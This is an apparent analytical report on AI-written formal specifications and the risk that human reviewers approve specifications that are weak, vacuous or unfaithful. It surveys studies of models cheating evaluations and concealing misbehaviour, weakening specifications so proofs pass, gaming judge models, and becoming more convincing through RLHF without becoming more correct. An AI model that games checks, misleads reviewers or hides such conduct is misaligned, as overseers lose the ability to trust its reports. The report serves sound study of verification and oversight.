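# AI-Written Specifications and the Persuasion of Human Reviewers

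## What a specification is and what a proof leaves to human judgement

A specification states what a program must do, not how it does it. Most programmers write theirs in ordinary language, if they write them at all. A smaller group, who work in formal methods, write specifications in languages that a machine can check, then prove mathematically that a program meets them. This was long rare because the proofs took so much work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

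AI models have begun to write programs and proofs, and increasingly they draft the specifications as well. People then have far less to read, but they must still judge whether the specification describes what they wanted, which no tool does for them. When a model has drafted the specification, they are judging text from the same kind of system whose work they are trying to check.

### From what people want to what a machine checks

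Intent is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement states that intent in ordinary language, such as "sort this list". A formal specification restates the requirement in a language with an exact meaning, such as Dafny or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

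The formal specification of a single function usually consists of a precondition, which is what the function may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which is what it must guarantee about its output. MIT's course reading *Designing Specifications* (2026) describes a function that finds a value in a list. The precondition is that the value occurs exactly once, and the postcondition is that the function returns the value's position. If a caller breaks the precondition by searching for a missing value, the function may return anything without violating its specification.

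A verifier is a program that checks a proof that the code meets the formal specification on every permitted input. A test is a single input paired with its expected output. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that a proof covers all permitted inputs, while tests cover finitely many.

A presentation from Lean (2026) contains a real specification of this kind. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean, then proved that compressing any data and decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fits within a stated maximum output size. The theorem is short and easy to understand, but it is weaker than it looks. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because it doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller or to follow zlib's format. The converted library also passed a test suite, which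 would presumably have exposed such a failure.

### A verified program that does not sort

An even smaller case comes from Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, a paper about a tool for catching specifications that miss what their authors meant. The requirement is to sort a list. Somebody writes the postcondition that the output is in increasing order, or more exactly:

for any two positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

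Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that no two items in the output are out of order. A verifier will accept a proof that an ordinary sorting routine meets this specification. It will also accept a proof for a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no items to be out of order, and for a program that always returns 1, 2, 3.

The missing clause is that the output contains the same items as the input. With that clause added, the empty list is wrong for every input except an empty one, and 1, 2, 3 is wrong unless the input contained exactly those numbers. The clause also has to count repeats. If it requires only that each list contain every number that appears in the other, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes, even though it drops a 3. With repeats counted, the two clauses together allow exactly one output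 for each list of numbers.

A specification that only requires customer records to be sorted by surname allows more than one correct output, because two Smiths can appear in either order. This need not be a fault. MIT calls such a specification "underdetermined", and programmers often leave choices open deliberately so that they can change the code later without disrupting anyone who relies on it. Whether the order of the Smiths matters depends on the users, so a reviewer can't determine it from the specification alone.

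The ordering clause is true of a sorted list, so readers can easily miss the omission. Lahiri describes a similar case that experts missed. GPT-4 had written a Dafny specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required that every item in the result occur in both inputs and that no item appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", even though an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check later found the fault. The fix changed a one-way implication into a two-way one, so that every item found in both inputs must also appear in the result.

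### The gap, stated in sets

Let P be what the program does, S what the specification allows, and I what people intend. Each is a set of pairs, an input with an output. P contains the pairs the program produces, S the pairs the specification permits, and I the pairs the people concerned would accept. (Assume that the program always returns something.) The verifier shows that

P ⊆ S,

meaning that everything the program does is something the specification allows. What people want is P ⊆ I. The proof delivers that only if

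S ⊆ I,

so that everything the specification allows is also something people would accept. Where S spills outside I, the program may still be right. An honest sorting routine sorts, even when its specification mentions nothing but order. But then it is right for reasons the proof does not cover, and a later version, rewritten for speed, could lose half the items and verify just the same.

No verifier checks S ⊆ I, because I is not a formal object. Writing I down in Dafny or Lean would only produce a second specification, which would raise the same question. Lahiri says a specification has no "oracle", the testers' word for an independent source of right answers, except the user. Even the user may not have a ready answer. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another expects 1, 3, 4, with the repeated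 number removed entirely. A formal specification has to use one of these readings, and whoever drafts it chooses which, possibly without noticing there was a choice.

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the user's needs. Grossman (2014), in *Specifications*, describes these as building the system right and building the right system. A verifier does only the first. Amster and colleagues use a benchmark with 182 Dafny examples in which somebody deliberately damaged either the requirement or the formal specification so that the two no longer matched. All 182 pass verification, but the benchmark's designers made that a condition, so the figure doesn't estimate how often such mismatches occur. It does show that a program can pass verification when its specification doesn't match the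 requirement.

The sets also let us define exactly how a specification can go wrong. A specification is faithful if its meaning matches the requirement or intent behind it, so S equals I. It is weak if it permits behaviour the intent rules out, so S contains pairs outside I. The ordering clause on its own is weak. A test suite, read as a specification, is weak for nearly all inputs, because it fixes the output for the tested inputs and allows any output for the rest.

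Preconditions are a less obvious source of weakness. A narrower precondition makes S larger, because the specification then allows any output for the inputs it leaves out. In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, Bugrara (2019) proved that a small blockchain program returns the length of the data it receives, but only for data up to 2¹⁶ bytes. He chose a round number because he had not found a quick way to work out the true limit, and he notes that the guarantee does not cover longer inputs. Most readers would accept that limit, but a similar one in a payment system might matter a good deal.

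A vacuous specification is the weakest kind and rules out nothing of interest, but it can look respectable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a project that translates mathematics into formal statements and relies on several automatic checks. It contains an example about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a pair of functions from optics.

The formal statement had passed a check on its back-translation, a rendering into ordinary language made without seeing the original. Only a review of the proof revealed that two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem could be proved but established nothing. Similarly, every program satisfies a specification whose precondition no input can meet, because the specification never requires the program to do anything.

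A specification can also be too strict. It then forbids behaviour that people would accept, so I contains pairs that lie outside S. A sorting specification would be too strict if it fixed the order of the two Smiths when nobody cared. This wastes effort because the verifier rejects good programs, but any program that passes is still acceptable if S lies inside I. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" when it is not too strict and "complete" when it is not weak. A specification can be both weak and too strict. In one Dafny example from Amster and colleagues, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the formal specification describes the array without its last element. The specification permits the wrong answer and forbids the right one, and a program that matches it verifies.

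### Why people proposed proofs in place of prose

The obvious alternative to proving things about a model's output is to have people read it, but training can make wrong output more convincing to them. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. Because the score reflects approval, a model can raise it by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that such training raised people's approval of answers and programs while barely improving correctness, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that user satisfaction and misleading language rose together.

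A proof checker applies fixed rules to each step, so a confident tone or a reassuring comment does not affect the result. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a proposal for controlling very capable AI on this property. They argue that even a hostile system cannot prove a falsehood, and that people can easily check its proofs without knowing anything about its aims. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest going further and training a reasoning system that interacts only with a theorem prover, so that it would never learn to communicate with people beyond formalising statements and reasoning about them.

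People still have to read the specification, and the hope is that it will be short. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line even though most mathematicians cannot audit its proof. In his division of labour, the verifier checks the answer and the human checks the question. Bugrara takes the whole field to rest on the premise that specifications are much simpler to understand than programs, and doubts that formal verification is useful where they are not.

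The early proposals were fairly cautious about who should write this short text. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to write it, with AI helping to check that nothing was missing. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They place intuitive human judgement near the bottom, hand-written formal specifications of limited properties higher, and specifications that an AI has assembled from human-audited parts higher still. That last option depends heavily on the audit. Kleppmann expects that once proof is automatic, the difficulty will move to defining the specification correctly. The relocation argument adds the claim that persuasion will move there too.

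Persuasion here means anything in the material a reviewer sees that makes approval more likely without making the specification more faithful. A comment above the ordering clause reading "guarantees a correctly sorted list" would qualify. A dozen clauses that are true but add nothing, placed around the one that matters, might also qualify. Persuasion doesn't require an intention to deceive, and the effect that Wen and colleagues measured was a by-product of ordinary training. A false acceptance is a reviewer's approval of an unfaithful specification, for whatever reason.

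### Who writes the specification and who approves it

How much room there is for persuasion depends on who drafts the specification. In the most conservative arrangement, a human writes the specification and the model has to meet it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system, CryptoProver, that produced proofs for two cryptographic libraries in real use. The model could not change the human-written specifications or the executable code, and automatic gates rejected any change that weakened the claim. The model could still try to cheat on the proof, and the experiments produced false successes before the gates blocked the known tricks. This arrangement does not stop people from writing unfaithful specifications themselves.

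In the next arrangement, a model drafts the specification and a human approves it. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with AI agents, works roughly this way. A specification agent analyses the developer's request and the existing code, asks the developer about anything missing or ambiguous, and turns the answers into a plan and a specification. A separate agent then writes the program from these. The questions may well draw out intent that the developer would never have written down, but the agent chooses which questions to ask.

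*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a design in which AI agents write all the code, proofs and theories. The design assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective, for instance by weakening a specification until it is trivial. It still trusts, among other things, the core of the proof assistant, several compilers, some small programs that read input files, and the human review of specifications. Engineers can test a compiler on millions of programs, but nobody has an equivalent test for a reviewer who must read a formal specification and decide whether S lies inside I.

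In the remaining arrangement, one model drafts the specification and another judges it, with no human in the approval step. Amster and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to show the judging model both the requirement and the formal specification and ask whether they agree. The question is then whether one model's text can mislead another, and people read at most the verdict. The rest of this report is mainly about the arrangement in which a model drafts and a human approves, so it treats models that judge specifications chiefly as aids to a human reviewer.

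## The argument that persuasion moves from prose to the specification

According to the relocation argument, persuasion still affects people who approve a formal specification and leave the code to a verifier, because much of what made bad code look good can also make a bad specification look good.

The argument has five premises:

1. The checker secures only the match between the program and the formal specification.
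2. Deciding whether the specification matches the intent takes judgement.
3. A model that drafts the specification chooses among many that it could satisfy.
4. Training or selection on approval favours drafts that get approved.
5. Reviewers make predictable errors.

Few people in formal methods dispute the first two claims, which are decades older than language models. On their own, they imply only that people will sometimes approve a bad specification by mistake. The other three claims concern models and their readers. If they hold, reviewers will be consistently swayed towards approval rather than just making occasional mistakes, but the evidence for these claims is less direct.

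### A proof compares two texts

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is the classic attack on program verification. Its main argument is that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody would ever read a proof about a program. This argument has held up poorly because a proof checker can now check a proof that nobody reads. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also believed that nobody could verify a system large enough for real work, but the seL4 kernel is at least a partial counterexample.

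Two of their smaller objections have held up better. The first is that requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. The second is that proving a program consistent with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, programmers fix a failing program with the specification in mind, or revise the specification in light of the failure, so the two stop being separate checks on each other.

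Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* and later said that it made excellent observations but reached the wrong conclusions. He also complained that it contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only the most naive proponents held.

When one model writes both the program and the specification, the two may not be independent. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe how an agent that misreads a request can, without trying to cheat, produce code and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. They divide the distance between what people want and what software does in use into four gaps, and conclude that checking a program against its specification closes only the gap between the program and the specification.

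Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call the result of a proof "relative consistency". In his example, people revise a specification each time they see an answer they didn't want. The specification first requires a program to split a number C into two factors, A and B, such that A × B = C. Somebody proves that the program meets this specification, then tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. They add a clause that neither factor may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 satisfies the new version.

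Smith did grant that people often find such faults while attempting a proof. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on translating descriptions of programs into formal specifications, counts how often this happens. It pairs each formal postcondition with a version that a computer can run, then tries to prove that the two agree. In a set of 300 problems, it reports 14 specification errors. Proof attempts alone exposed two, human review alone exposed nine, and both methods exposed the other three. In all nine cases that only human review caught, the proof had already succeeded, because the runnable version agreed with a postcondition that was itself wrong. Fourteen errors are too few to give a reliable ratio, but they do show that a proof can succeed when the specification is wrong.

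### Why the second comparison needs judgement

Smith worried more that the specification and the program could both be wrong about the world. In October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Nobody had predicted this, so Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have exposed the problem. The specification would have made the same assumptions about the sky as the program. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, made the point more strongly in a column that egdaylight quotes, tracing virtually all accidents involving software to "unsafe requirements".

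Smith also imagined a contract with a supplier for a refrigerator. It specifies the internal temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but it doesn't require that the refrigerator be quiet, weigh less than a ton or not throw projectiles when the door opens. Human suppliers use common sense to fill in such requirements, and Smith observed that the programs of his day had none. That is less true now. A language model drafting the specification would probably include noise and weight without being asked, which is an advantage of letting it draft. But the verifier still checks only the clauses it is given, and somebody has to decide whether they cover enough.

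Examples can settle parts of this. If a user states that 14 should give 2 and 7, a machine can check a specification against that answer. But the user has to think of trying 14 and supply the answer.

### What a drafter is free to choose

A sorting program satisfies the two-clause specification from the previous section, which requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. It also satisfies a specification that requires only order, one that requires only that the output be as long as the input, and one with no clauses. In set notation, the verifier accepts any S that contains P, however large S is. Weakening a specification never makes a valid proof fail, and it often makes the proof easier to find. A drafter under pressure to deliver something that verifies therefore has a reason to write a weaker specification.

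Models have acted on such pressure. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes experiments in which models received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. Some models tried to make the specification trivial to meet, so the researchers barred changes to it. That remedy works when a human has written the specification. If the model drafts it, the specification can be as weak as the reviewer will accept.

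A drafter that is free to choose badly will not necessarily do so, and a careful one can expose its choices. Sion and April propose a document that lists what a developer must demonstrate before release. An agent may draft the document, and a human approves it. It records ambiguities as open questions so that the agent does not settle them silently. In their example, the requirement is that users can read only the documents they own, and the open question is whether an administrator may read everything. The idea is attractive, but its effect on reviewers is unknown because their experiments did not produce any of these documents.

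Reviewers rarely see a specification's clauses alone, and the names, comments and explanation that accompany them can sway their judgment. Readers may assume that a condition named "isSorted" means sorted, whatever its definition requires. A comment can give the same impression in more detail. A hurried reviewer may read only the accompanying explanation closely, and because it is ordinary prose, any habit of sounding convincing that a model picked up in training can appear there too.

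A long draft can look thorough while leaving the reader less time for each clause. When a draft borrows definitions, part of its meaning is in another file. The Dafny specification of common elements, which expert reviewers overrated, relies on a condition called InArray that is defined elsewhere. If that definition searched only the first half of the array, the clause that uses it would look the same.

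Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, since reviewers see nothing to disagree with. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written specifications, warns that a specification can look plausible but be flawed because its precondition is incomplete or it omits a frame condition, which states what a program must leave unchanged. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites audits of formal mathematics that found statements that compiled despite missing or added hypotheses.

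People omit requirements from specifications even without a model's help. *The Specification Spectrum*, an article on reducing guesswork in AI-written code, recommends property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many random inputs. Its sample rule for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in order.

### Cheating a scorer and persuading a person

Wen and colleagues measured the training effect on answers and programs. Nobody in the studies below trained a model on people's approval of specifications, so the case for the fourth premise rests on evidence from related tasks.

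METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had run on the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if they were discarded. METR trusts none of these figures as a measure of capability, and it notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It also lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies.

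Training appears to make models more likely to game specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score well by doing something the designers had not intended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate, and the countermeasures they tried when running the models reduced it but did not eliminate it.

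In these results, a model beats a scoring program by finding a gap between what the program measures and what its designers wanted. The model doesn't have to convince anyone, so the results are not evidence about persuasion. Once engineers find the gap, they can often close it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a sudden surge in a theorem-proving model's pass rate around the 80th step of training. The engineers traced the surge to loopholes in the scoring, repaired the scoring and resumed training from that step, after which the cheating largely stopped.

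A reviewer's tendency to be swayed by confident comments is harder to detect than a flaw in a fixed scorer, because slowly rising approval rates look like good news, and no one can correct it quickly. But unlike a fixed scorer, a person can become suspicious, ask a question or refuse to sign. METR's finding supports the general claim that models under optimisation pressure find gaps in whatever judges them, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol, or any other model, drafts specifications that mislead people.

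*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an automated optimiser revised a model's instructions so that a second model, acting as judge, would approve the first one's reasoning. Changes in wording that added no content raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The judge responded to text, as a human reviewer does, though people may not share its weaknesses. The case also shows that the effect doesn't depend on training the drafting model. A team that generates ten drafts and keeps whichever one gets through review fastest is also selecting for approval.

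Selection of this kind works only if reviewers err in regular ways. If their errors were purely random, no feature of a draft would make approval more likely, and a model would have nothing to learn. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) is part of the evidence that reviewers' errors are not purely random.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up to show how the quantities interact. A model drafts 1,000 specifications, of which 15% are unfaithful. A reviewer approves 90% of the faithful drafts and 40% of the unfaithful ones. The approved specifications then include 765 faithful ones and 60 unfaithful ones, so review reduces the unfaithful share from 15% to about 7%.

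Now let the drafts become more convincing without becoming more faithful, so that the reviewer approves 80% of the unfaithful ones. There are now 120 unfaithful approvals out of 885, or about 14%, and the review has achieved almost nothing. In general, if b is the share of unfaithful drafts, f the approval rate for faithful drafts and u the rate for unfaithful ones, then

unfaithful share of approved specifications = bu / (bu + (1 − b)f).

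The table keeps f at 90%.

| Unfaithful drafts | False acceptance | Unfaithful share after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | 7% |
| 15% | 80% | 14% |
| 15% | 90% | 15% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% |

The last row matters for the relocation argument because it shows that greater persuasiveness doesn't always leave people with worse specifications. If a more persuasive model also makes fewer mistakes, its specifications can be better than those of a less persuasive, less accurate model, even though people have become worse at catching mistakes. The damage is greatest when a model's persuasiveness improves faster than its accuracy.

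Repeated submission is a separate risk. If an unfaithful draft can go to a new reviewer after each rejection, and each reviewer has an independent 0.4 chance of approving it, the chance that it passes within three tries is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. If every draft in the first scenario gets three tries, the unfaithful share of approved specifications rises from 7% to about 12%. Real reviewers are not independent. If they all missed the same faults, a draft rejected once would be rejected every time, and the chance of approval would stay at 0.4. A model that rewrote the presentation between attempts, without fixing the fault, could raise that chance.

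### Why the target may shrink as it moves

Kleppmann sees it as progress that the difficulty moves from proof to specification, because writing a specification is far easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. He expects people to stop looking at AI-written code, much as they ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. He also imagines AI agents translating between ordinary and formal language, and calls the loss of subtleties in the process a "manageable risk".

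The comparison with compilers is the weak point, because a compiler starts from a formal language, whereas autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements, starts from text that has no formal definition. Autoformalization therefore joins the trusted computing base, the set of components that every later guarantee relies on and that nothing else in the system checks. Whether the risk is manageable depends on rates like those in the invented example, and Kleppmann does not estimate them.

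Still, specifications have advantages over prose and code, most obviously that they can be short. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. Sion and April expect the document their reviewers approve to grow with the number of requirements and risks rather than the size of the program.

This works best where the intent can be stated briefly, as in sorting or compression. De Millo and colleagues pointed to the payroll of the French national railway, which involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and thought that the specifications of real systems were often about as large as the systems. *The Specification Spectrum* describes a "specification inversion", in which the formal specification of a messy application is longer and harder to write than the application. Specifications also grow when a guarantee extends beyond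 the program. A theorem that covers the compiler, the chip and the machinery the program controls has to describe all of them, and its statement can become as much work to read as code.

A formal clause also has a fixed meaning. Two people can read "remove duplicates" differently and never find out, whereas a line of Dafny has one correct reading, though a reader may not know what it is. Suppose somebody proves that a translation from Python into Lean preserves the behaviour of every program, but the theorem includes an easily missed assumption that the program finishes running. The theorem is precise, but it guarantees less than its readers are likely to think, and it may be useless for a program whose fault is that it never stops.

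Because a specification has a fixed meaning, a reviewer can test it on cases instead of just reading it. Lahiri describes a way to do this without a program. The reviewer takes an input with its correct output, checks that the specification accepts the pair, then alters the output and checks that the specification rejects it. For the input 3, 1, 3, the ordering clause correctly accepts 1, 3, 3, but it also accepts an empty list, which exposes the fault.

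Examples can help with judging code too. With TiCoder, a tool that asks users to approve or reject sample inputs and outputs, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time, up from 40%. The method's usefulness depends on the cases, though, and someone who never thinks to change the output to an empty list will learn nothing from it.

Other people or models can check a formal specification for the user by looking for an input and output that it permits but the user would reject. Finding such a pair may take skill, but the user can recognise it quickly, and one pair is enough to rule out a draft, however well it reads. Sion and April tested a related idea on programs. They planted 46 faults in three small services and found that a model working in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation, detected more of them than the builder's own tests did. The model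 also exposed ambiguities in the specification, but got a few expected answers wrong. A model from a different company detected no more, so the gain seems to have come from the fresh context. Their faults were in code, however, and a clause missing from a specification may be harder to find than a planted bug.

One Lean user writes top-level theorem statements with as little AI assistance as possible, so that only the user's own mistakes affect them, and hopes that those mistakes are random. The user may still forget the clause about repeated items, but no training process has favoured that mistake for being hard to notice. This approach requires the user to be able to write Lean. Kleppmann notes that reading and writing formal specifications still takes expertise, and people without it depend on a model's draft or on its explanation of what the draft means.

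## How often AI-written specifications miss what was asked

The invented example above assumed that 15% of a model's drafts were unfaithful. Published measurements range from about 10% to well over 50%, depending on the model, the programming language, the task and how the researchers decide that a specification is wrong.

### Three meanings of "verified"

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that a single verification score combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

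To show that the answers can differ, they reran a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. In this pipeline, a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that mentioned a predicate (a named condition, such as "isSorted") or a function from the specification. That share was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other sets of Python problems.

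Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, probably because the model followed the prompt's worked example. That example showed a function without a postcondition, followed by sample calls with their expected answers. Dafny assumes those answers when it verifies the program and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny therefore proved that these programs were well formed and would finish, but nothing general about their output. In the earlier notation, S contained every possible output.

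The programs themselves were mostly good, and 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the score rather than the pipeline. Someone who read only "99.1% verified" would credit the proofs for reliability that came from the model's skill at programming.

The 1.9% figure also needs careful interpretation because it comes from a syntactic check that looks only for a named predicate. The check rejects a good postcondition, such as "the result is twice x", if it is written directly in the program, and it accepts a named predicate that is always true. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of specifications that are faithful. Since the experiment used one model and one style of prompt, the figure is also weak evidence of what models do when asked for a postcondition.

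For a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues built their own pipeline, in which one AI agent writes the specification, others write the program and the proof, and the system rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. They ran it with the same model on two sets of Rust problems. In the first set, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified attempts (11.5%) failed tests the model had not seen. In the second, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%).

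If the tests and the tools are right, each of these failures exposes a bad specification, because the proof shows that the program's output lies inside S and the failed test shows that it lies outside I. But the compiler could have changed the program's behaviour when translating it from Dafny to Rust, the code connecting the program to the tests could be faulty, or a test could have the wrong answer. The paper doesn't estimate how many failures each of these problems caused.

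### Running a postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A larger limitation of hidden tests is that they run the program, so they can't detect a weak specification if the program happens to be right. Finding the weakness requires testing the specification itself.

Vempaty and colleagues automate Lahiri's method of trying altered outputs with Post2Exe, a tool from an earlier Rust benchmark. Post2Exe turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and an output and should return true if the output is right and false otherwise.

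One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its postcondition, a predicate with the reassuring name "MaxCorrect", requires only that the output be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification. Dafny accepts the proof, and the proof refers to the specification, so the program passes both of the weaker checks. Running the postcondition exposes the fault, because it is true for 0 as well as for the right answer, 7.

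The choice of wrong outputs matters here too. Suppose a programmer repairs MaxCorrect by requiring that no item in the list be larger than the output. The new version rejects 0 but accepts 100. A complete version also requires the output to be in the list.

| Output for 5, 3, 7 | At least 0 | No item is larger | No item is larger, and the output is in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | true | true | true |
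| 0 (wrong) | true | false | false |
| 5 (wrong) | true | false | false |
| 100 (wrong) | true | true | false |

Checking a specification against correct outputs can also expose errors. For the list −5, −3, the correct answer is −3, but the original predicate rejects it. The predicate is therefore too strict as well as too weak, though a test suite of only positive numbers would miss the first problem.

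*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, shows how to choose wrong cases systematically. It sorts them by whether they violate the precondition or the postcondition. One task is to remove the item at a given position, counting from 0. Removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. A request to remove position 5 violates the precondition because the list has no such position. The wrong outputs are [1, 2, 4], which is too short; [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an item before the gap; and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes an item after it. Each breaks exactly one clause of the human-written postcondition. If a model's draft accepts [2, 2, 4, 5], the clause about earlier items is probably missing or wrong.

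Vempaty and colleagues applied Post2Exe to the 1,316 attempts in their larger Rust set that had verified and passed the hidden tests, and also compared each precondition against a reference. Only 535 attempts (40.7%) passed both checks. Since the code and proofs of the rest had already passed, the fault presumably lay in their specifications or in the checking. The paper doesn't report how many failures came from weak postconditions and how many from preconditions that differed from the reference, and some of those differences may be harmless. Even so, the hidden-test failure rate of 14.8% looks like a poor guide to how many of these specifications were faulty.

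### When the prover may be at fault

Some postconditions are hard to run. A clause that begins "for every integer" has infinitely many cases, so a computer can't check them one by one. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking for a proof about each test case in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A model tries to prove that the specification accepts the test's right output. If a model can prove that the specification accepts a wrong output, the specification is weak.

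Six models wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems, each working from a description of the problem and a correct program. (If the program were faulty, the specification could also copy the fault.) Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, checked all the results. A specification passed if it compiled and the prover could show that it accepted every correct output, about 756 per problem on average, but could not show that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's own specifications had the highest pass rate, at 28%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus each had a rate of about 15%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 1.2%.

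A proof may fail because the specification is wrong or because the prover is too weak to show that it is right, so these scores don't mean that 72% of Gemini's specifications were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues also wrote specifications by hand for all 164 problems and had experienced colleagues review them. The same prover confirmed only 30.5% of these as accepting every correct output. The best model's score was thus close to what the prover could confirm for careful human work.

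Many of the failures would never have reached a reviewer because the specifications didn't compile. This was true of 36 of Gemini's 164 specifications. Among the three strongest models, the most common cause of compilation errors was mixing up types, for instance treating Rocq's natural numbers and integers as interchangeable. A compiler always catches such errors, so they take effort to fix but can't mislead anyone.

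A specification that compiles can still be too strict. One HumanEval task asks for the longest string in a list, or the first of them if several tie. Claude 4.5 Opus tried to express "first" by requiring that the position of the chosen string be no later than the position of any string of maximum length. But the same string can occur twice. In the list "a", "a", the chosen string occurs at positions 0 and 1, and the clause applies to every pair of positions, so it requires 1 to be no greater than 0. No output can satisfy the specification for this list. Anyone who tried to prove a correct program against the specification for all lists would find this fault.

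The most encouraging result is that this method found no weak specifications, meaning ones that passed on all the right outputs but also accepted a wrong one. Yang and colleagues suggest that simple programs leave little room for weak specifications and that a broad set of tests leaves less. This result is hard to reconcile with the Rust experiment, where three in five specifications failed, though the models here were given a correct program and the tasks differed.

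The method may also have missed some weak specifications. It used only ten wrong outputs per problem, and the prover attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the output. It could therefore miss a weakness by wrongly judging that an output was rejected. I think the result suggests that weakness is uncommon, though not necessarily absent, among the simplest specifications, which are the ones the prover could handle.

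### When a model works from its own specification

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model has to use the specification it writes, whereas the experiments above evaluate a specification after it is written. The model reads a requirement, drafts a formal specification and then writes a program that must verify against that draft. It can't change the specification once it has started on the program, so it can't fix a failing proof by deleting a clause.

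The benchmark has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python, and each language has its own verifier. For every problem, people wrote a hidden list of conditions the specification should contain. An automatic solver checks whether the clauses of the model's draft logically imply each promised behaviour on the list. For preconditions, the solver checks the reverse implication, so a draft gets no credit for requiring more of the input than the list does.

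Qian and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% verified and had a specification that covered the whole list. So nearly four in ten verified programs met a specification scored as incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with about 60% of problems fully solved and about 85% verified.

The averages hide large differences between languages. This table combines the four models' results from a single attempt without repairs.

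| Language | Verified | Verified with a complete specification | Share of verified programs with an incomplete specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 56% | 17% | 70% |
| Java | 82% | 47% | 42% |
| Rust | 72% | 49% | 32% |
| Python | 75% | 63% | 15% |

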